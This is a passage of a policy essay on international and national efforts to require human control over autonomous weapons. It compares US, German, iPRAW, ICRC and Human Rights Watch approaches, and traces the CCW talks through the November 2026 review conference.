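The American preference for "appropriate human judgment" reflects a different emphasis. According to Dahlmann and colleagues, American delegates care most about whether an attack carries out the commander's intent and has the right effects, while countries such as Germany want to regulate the decision process more closely. The American wording comes from Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The U.S. Department of Defense summarizes the directive as requiring that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy covers only that department, and Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in using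 armed drones.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, which made it due by early September. It also requires the AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action, which is close to iPRAW's combination of understanding and intervention.

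"Appropriate" has no agreed definition either. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites a 2016 statement in which the United States called the vagueness deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the setting. Dahlmann and colleagues say much the same about control, and the German delegation, which uses the word "control", does not insist on constant physical control. Roff, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, argues that the two terms mean essentially the same thing, since American doctrine also places the duties of distinction and proportionality on people, not weapons. Some allies combine the two terms. British doctrine, according to the Australian Army's website The Cove, refers to meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement".

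A bill in Congress would bring American law closer to iPRAW's standard. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would require human supervision, a way to intervene or end the operation, adequate monitoring data, and records of how the system selected its targets.

The two terms could still produce different results for the system that fires back. A commander who switches it on to silence whatever attacks the base has arguably exercised judgment, and the return fire carries out that intention. This would not be enough under iPRAW's approach, because nobody has assessed the particular source of the attack. American officials could demand the same assessment by reading "appropriate" strictly, but the word alone does not require it.

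### Amoroso's graded scheme

Amoroso and Tamburrini tie the type of control to the type of use. They adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, with five levels:

- L1: a person selects the target and starts the attack.
- L2: a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
- L3: a program selects the target, but a person must approve the attack.
- L4: a program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
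- L5: a program selects and attacks targets without any human involvement after activation.

The scheme applies L1 or L2 by default and excludes L5 altogether. States may agree on if-then exceptions based on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. MANTIS and the American Phalanx may run at L4 because they are purely defensive. Return fire would probably fall outside this exception, so a person would have to choose the target. The SGR-A1 needs L3, since a person has to check whether the people it targets are still lawful targets. Abilities that make a weapon less predictable, such as circling in search of targets, learning or operating in a swarm, count in favour of L1 or L2.

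The levels are meant to keep people in three roles: preventing a malfunction from turning into an unlawful attack, ensuring that someone is answerable, and leaving decisions about life to a moral agent. An operator at L3 who approves every proposal without looking would fulfil none of them, so the two authors also require training and a system designed to explain its proposals.

Hoffberger-Pippan reviews Amoroso's 2020 book, which outlines a future regulation based on scenarios that call for different types and levels of control. She calls these ideas "immensely helpful". Amoroso also uses abstract scenarios to test whether an autonomous weapon would be lawful. Hoffberger-Pippan concedes that some readers might find this an over-simplification, but she values it as a first orientation. The central message she draws from the book, and one Amoroso agrees with, is that a "one-size-fits-it-all"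 solution will be impossible.

The graded scheme, however, keeps a new weapon at L1 or L2 unless states have agreed on an exception. The three factors alone include no such default, so the force that wants to use the weapon weighs the circumstances itself, and it has an obvious interest in finding that light supervision is enough.

### What a commander can know in advance

The minimum standard is clear at the extremes. It rules out a weapon that nobody can stop, and one whose operator has no idea what is happening around the target. Between these extremes, the three factors cover what a commander should consider but set no thresholds. "Close" interaction at a border could mean one operator for each weapon or one for twenty. Dahlmann and colleagues accept this limitation because they think no definition of human control will suit every operation, so only an approximate formula is possible.

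Commanders already work with standards of this kind, since proportionality has no numerical threshold either. In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, McFarland notes that IHL does not explicitly require any specific degree of intervention, but that personnel must be able to intervene enough to meet the obligations they normally bear. A commander can test this before launch by listing the legal judgments still open and naming who will make them. Someone has to be watching at the border because nobody can know in advance whether a soldier will surrender, while there may be little left to judge when the target is a missile on the open sea.

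The test is hardest to apply to weapons that search a limited area. Amoroso and Tamburrini assign L1 to missiles that a crew fires together at a particular line of tanks, because the crew has chosen the line, even though each missile finds its own tank. The British Brimstone missile could also search a "kill box" that its operator had marked out, and hit targets the operator had not individually selected. Amoroso and Tamburrini regard this as borderline but would not make an exception for it. The three factors could support either answer, since the missile can't circle and the box limits its search, but nobody has checked the object it hits.

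The American rules leave a similar gap. Just Security describes a brigade that launches drones against a tank formation seen twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has scattered, and it is unclear whether the original decision allows them to hunt for the individual tanks.

An earlier version of Britain's Brimstone missile worked only in autonomous mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement for Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modification that would let a person select the target by laser. The crews had a definite rule because Britain had already decided how much control the missile needed in that campaign.

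## From a general duty to working rules

Dahlmann and colleagues propose a new treaty rule under the CCW that would require human control in general terms. Non-binding documents, such as collections of best practice, would explain how control should vary with the operation. The rule would sharply restrict autonomous functions and amount to a ban on autonomous weapons in the narrow sense, meaning those without sufficient human control. States would not have to describe the banned weapon, a task that had proved difficult in the German parliament.

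This division suits the authors' view that no single definition of control fits every operation. Amending a treaty takes years and needs the consent of many governments, while experts can revise a handbook when sensors or tactics change. But a government that has accepted only the general duty can claim to fulfil it in its own way.

Russia wants roughly that freedom. In September 2026 its delegate told a preparatory meeting that human control helps ensure compliance with IHL, but that states should choose its "specific forms and methods", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Even so, under the proposal other states could accuse Russia of breaking a treaty, not merely a political promise. Hoffberger-Pippan thinks the duty already exists in law, so for her a treaty would confirm it and end the argument among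 the states that joined.

iPRAW's recommendations to the GGE also put the human role at the centre. iPRAW's *Building Blocks for a Regulation of LAWS and Human Control* (2021) divides the task into three blocks: the challenges that a regulation has to address, the human element, and the elements of the legal and practical framework itself. In its study of national rules a month later, iPRAW sorted the challenges that governments mention into legal, ethical and security-related ones. The last group includes arms races and the spread of the technology to terrorists. A duty of human control addresses the legal and ethical worries directly, but does less for security, since states can race to build well-supervised weapons too.

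### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

The main alternative is a "two-tier" treaty, which would ban some autonomous weapons and set conditions for using the others. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contains wording for such rules, which would prohibit any autonomous weapon that a person's presence can trigger or whose target profile represents people. The paper also supports a ban on using weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. People would have to exercise judgment and control over the remaining weapons, which could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars.

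Human Rights Watch wants a similar structure. In *Crunch Time Killer Robots* (2021), it called for a ban on systems that target people, and for prohibitions and regulations to preserve meaningful human control. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), it asked for more precision, including an explicit prohibition on systems that inherently lack such control.

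These schemes differ most from the general duty in the case of the border weapon. Suppose it recognises combatants and fires at them by itself, while a soldier watches and can stop it. Dahlmann and colleagues ask for close supervision at a border but do not rule the weapon out. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch would forbid it however attentive the soldier was, because it targets people.

The ICRC would also rule out using autonomous weapons against objects that are military objectives only because of their use. Its example is a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry troops. The bus is a lawful target while it serves that purpose, but may have returned to civilian use by the time an autonomous weapon finds it. The ICRC's limit would prevent a force from using an autonomous weapon against the bus, whereas the general duty would allow it if someone monitored the situation closely enough.

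The general duty could in turn forbid a weapon that the ICRC's outright bans would not cover. An example is a weapon that hunts tanks in an empty desert, behaves predictably and cannot be recalled. Its targets are military by nature and its effects may be foreseeable, so neither ban would apply. It would still fail iPRAW's minimum standard, which requires that someone be able to intervene. The ICRC's second tier might restrict its use, and Human Rights Watch's additional prohibition might cover it. Even under the general duty, however, a finding that the weapon is forbidden would depend on a standard that Dahlmann and colleagues would probably leave to a non-binding document, so the weapon's owner could dispute the finding.

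A ban on targeting people is easier to apply than the general duty, because a reviewer can check a weapon's target profile before an army buys it. The ICRC also expects the ban to help outside war. It warns that police forces could adopt anti-personnel systems, and that armed groups could acquire or modify them. The general duty covers more kinds of weapon but requires a judgment in each case. States could adopt both, and the ICRC's proposals come close to combining them.

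### Germany's three courses

Dahlmann and colleagues did not expect a binding rule soon because they thought the United States, other NATO members, Russia and probably China would refuse one. They saw three options for Germany.

Germany could promote a treaty outside the CCW without these states. The authors objected that this would waste the chance to use common norms to restrain arms competition at least a little. A treaty among states that already favour control would leave the most heavily armed states free to keep competing.

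Germany could also accept the deadlock and do without international rules. They rejected this because Germany needs a common standard with its partners in any case. The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research and development, makes human control a condition of support, but nobody had settled how to check whether a project meets it. France, Germany and Spain also had to agree on how much control to require in the Future Combat Air System, their joint project for combat aircraft and drones.

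The authors lean toward the third course, which was to keep the Geneva talks going through less contentious steps. Germany could support non-binding documents and work out the GGE's guiding principles in more detail, using its experience as a mediator. This might keep the United States, Russia and China involved and persuade them to make concessions. The talks could also produce one non-binding document after another, a risk the authors do not discuss at length.

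They also recommended steps within Germany. The Bundestag had rejected a ban, but its parties seemed close to agreeing to require human control. The Bundestag could endorse that requirement, the government could add it to its AI strategy, and the armed forces could state their own position. A future coalition agreement could make human control a test for new weapons. None of these steps would need Russia's consent, and they would give German diplomats a clearer position to defend in Geneva.

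Hoffberger-Pippan kept working on how to achieve regulation as the talks stalled. She and colleagues wrote an SWP paper on the failure of the expert talks in 2022. In April 2023, she and Vanessa Vohs turned to industry's role in the debate in *Taming the Lions*. In June 2024, she and the Austrian diplomat Andreas Bilgeri held an online discussion of future paths for regulation. CAIML's announcement of the event, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), attributes the lack of progress mainly to Russia and names the UN General Assembly and the Human Rights Council as alternative forums.

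This is a wider choice of forums than in the 2021 paper, but it is not evidence that Hoffberger-Pippan had changed position on the rule. A person can think that human control should be a legal duty and still look for a different place to negotiate it. The announcement also describes only what the speakers would discuss, not which forum Hoffberger-Pippan preferred.

### What national rules already do

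Much of the work would fall to national authorities whatever the treaty said, because armies write the specifications for weapons and train the people who use them. iPRAW therefore compared China, Japan, Russia, the United States, and Germany together with the EU. Its researchers used only public sources and did not try to cover every CCW state. They found few rules directly on autonomous weapons. Most of the rules they found concerned AI or other enabling technology, and several governments concentrated on civilian uses. In Japan and Germany, for instance, the economics ministries played key roles in drafting the AI strategies, which hardly mentioned the military.

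The reviews that states carry out before they adopt a new weapon differed considerably:

| State | What iPRAW found in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Germany | A formal review procedure since 2015–16, which considers only the usual and intended uses of a weapon |
| Japan | Reviews under IHL, and a proposal that states report on them each year under the CCW |
| Russia | Tests of prototypes for compliance with IHL; it regards the duty to review as customary law |
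| China | Rules on testing military equipment, but no public rule that refers to the treaty duty to review weapons |
| United States | Not bound by the treaty duty, but its own directives require legal reviews; autonomous weapons undergo one before development and another before deployment |

These reviews matter to Hoffberger-Pippan's approach because some forms of control are possible only if engineers build them in. During an attack, an officer cannot add a comprehensible display or a reliable way to abort. A reviewer can ask for both during design, and a procurement office can write them into the contract. The European Defence Fund already influences design by refusing to fund weapons that do not allow human control over their critical functions.

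Reviews are limited, though, because both the German and the American procedures examine a weapon's intended and usual uses. A reviewer might approve a ship's missile defence for the open sea, and the navy might later switch it on near a busy strait. Someone would then have to reassess it, or the commander would have to notice that it was approved for different surroundings. iPRAW also found that most rules governed the deployment of autonomous weapons only implicitly. It recommended that states share their practices on rules of engagement and on training operators and commanders.

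Testing was another weakness. iPRAW cited an assessment Congress had commissioned, which found the testing of AI "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety" of its applications. Methods have advanced in the several years since, but that does not affect iPRAW's recommendation that reviewers examine the training data as well as the finished software, and check whether criteria written for older weapons still suit systems with autonomous functions.

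Countries can do all this without waiting for a treaty. iPRAW expected their practice to influence what a later CCW protocol could contain. But practice can also weaken a norm. If several armies treat a brief glance at a screen as sufficient control, their lawyers may later cite that habit as the accepted standard.

### Opponents who fight faster

A state that insists on human control may lose to one that does not. Dahlmann and colleagues raise this problem themselves, citing a working paper by the German army's development office on the possible need to fight "at machine speed". They ask how well Germany could defend itself and its allies against a more heavily automated opponent.

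They answer briefly that even then, Germany would have to respect legal and ethical limits and consider what arms control could achieve. This is a reason not to abandon the law under pressure, but it does not show that a force that obeys the law can win. Elsewhere in the paper they argue, more practically, that commanders want control for their own purposes, because an unpredictable weapon may fail to achieve the mission's aim or may escalate a conflict. That is a good argument against unreliable weapons, but a weaker one against a fast weapon that does what its user expects.

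Their flexible idea of control answers this objection better, although they do not offer it as a reply. They accept that MANTIS may fire without approval for each shot, so the duty need not slow a defence against incoming shells, where speed matters most. The hard cases are attacks on people or mobile launchers, where a pause to check the target may let it escape or shoot first. Human control is a military disadvantage in those cases, and a state that accepts the duty has to accept some of that disadvantage.

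The disadvantage would be smaller if opponents accepted the same rule, which helps explain why Dahlmann and colleagues were reluctant to proceed without the major powers. Common rules would also have to be verifiable to reassure anyone, which is difficult when a rule concerns decisions.

### The text of September 2026

In 2023 the CCW states told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so the group could draft rules without deciding whether they would be binding. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it after each round. Forty-two countries called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and more than 70 supported that position a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

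The rules on control changed between drafts. In a briefing note, Article 36 (2025) found that the draft had two tiers, a positive obligation to ensure "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and a prohibition linked to it. The obligation remained in January 2026, but Human Rights Watch complained that the text no longer made clear that a lack of control would justify a prohibition. Drafters had also removed a requirement that the weapons' effects be predictable and explainable to those responsible for using them. The ICRC's comments suggest that similar language returned in the July draft. But that draft had no ban on targeting people, and it no longer limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

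The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report's definition, which Sari discusses in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), covers weapons and technological components that, in combination, can find, choose and lethally attack a target without an operator's intervention. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". The chair said the new phrase, "operating together", meant the same, but Sari doubts it. In a network, one sensor may find a target today and another tomorrow, so it may be impossible to say in advance which equipment belongs to the weapon. States might then have to review sensors and software that are not weapons by themselves.

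This wide reading would help address the gradual loss of control across many linked systems, which also worries Dahlmann and colleagues. But the GGE's definition is narrower in another respect than the one they took from the ICRC. MANTIS selects and attacks incoming shells, but destroying a shell does not normally kill anyone, so the system arguably falls outside it.

The chair told the preparatory meeting that the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law of armed conflict, and specifies how people are to exercise them. He also mentioned measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life and measures on responsibility. Turkey's delegate quoted the phrase as "control and human judgment", according to a United Nations transcript. The adjective can apply to both nouns in the older phrase, "human judgment and control", but only to "judgment" in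 the new one. A government could therefore argue that technical control is enough, although Hoffberger-Pippan's general duty requires control by people.

Turkey added that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant, direct control. Hoffberger-Pippan could accept both statements, since she derives the duty from existing IHL and does not equate control with manual steering. But Turkey also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument, which Dahlmann and colleagues wanted the CCW to adopt.

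Treaty supporters were divided between relief and disappointment. Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Morales reported in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* (2026) that the UN had defined autonomous weapons but weakened control over them. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

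In 2021, Dahlmann and colleagues proposed a short binding duty with non-binding guidance under it. The GGE has worked in the reverse order, producing a good deal of guidance, including measures for testing and use, but no binding duty. The softer course that Dahlmann and colleagues recommended to Germany led Russia, China and the United Kingdom to welcome a common text, but it had not yet secured the most important concession.

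### The review conference and the General Assembly

The CCW states had a chance to take that step at their review conference in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. Six of these seven had joined Germany in an earlier paper on the need for human control, which Dahlmann and colleagues cite. Germany did not join the new proposal, though that alone does not mean it opposed it.

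The proposal failed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November the conference agreed to continue for two more years and to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the decision leaves open whether any future measures will be binding, and attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, writes that Russia blocked formal negotiations. A single government can block them because the CCW decides by consensus among its 128 members.

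The General Assembly can adopt resolutions by vote, and it passed its first on autonomous weapons in 2023. It later held consultations under resolution 79/62, where the GGE's chair explained the rolling text. Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* records him telling delegates that a legally binding instrument went beyond his group's mandate. The Assembly could give negotiators a broader mandate over Russia's objection. But its resolutions do not create a treaty duty by themselves, and a treaty negotiated there would bind only the states that joined it. In 2021, Dahlmann and colleagues saw this as the drawback of leaving the CCW. After November's result, Germany has to weigh it against at least two more years without a binding rule.
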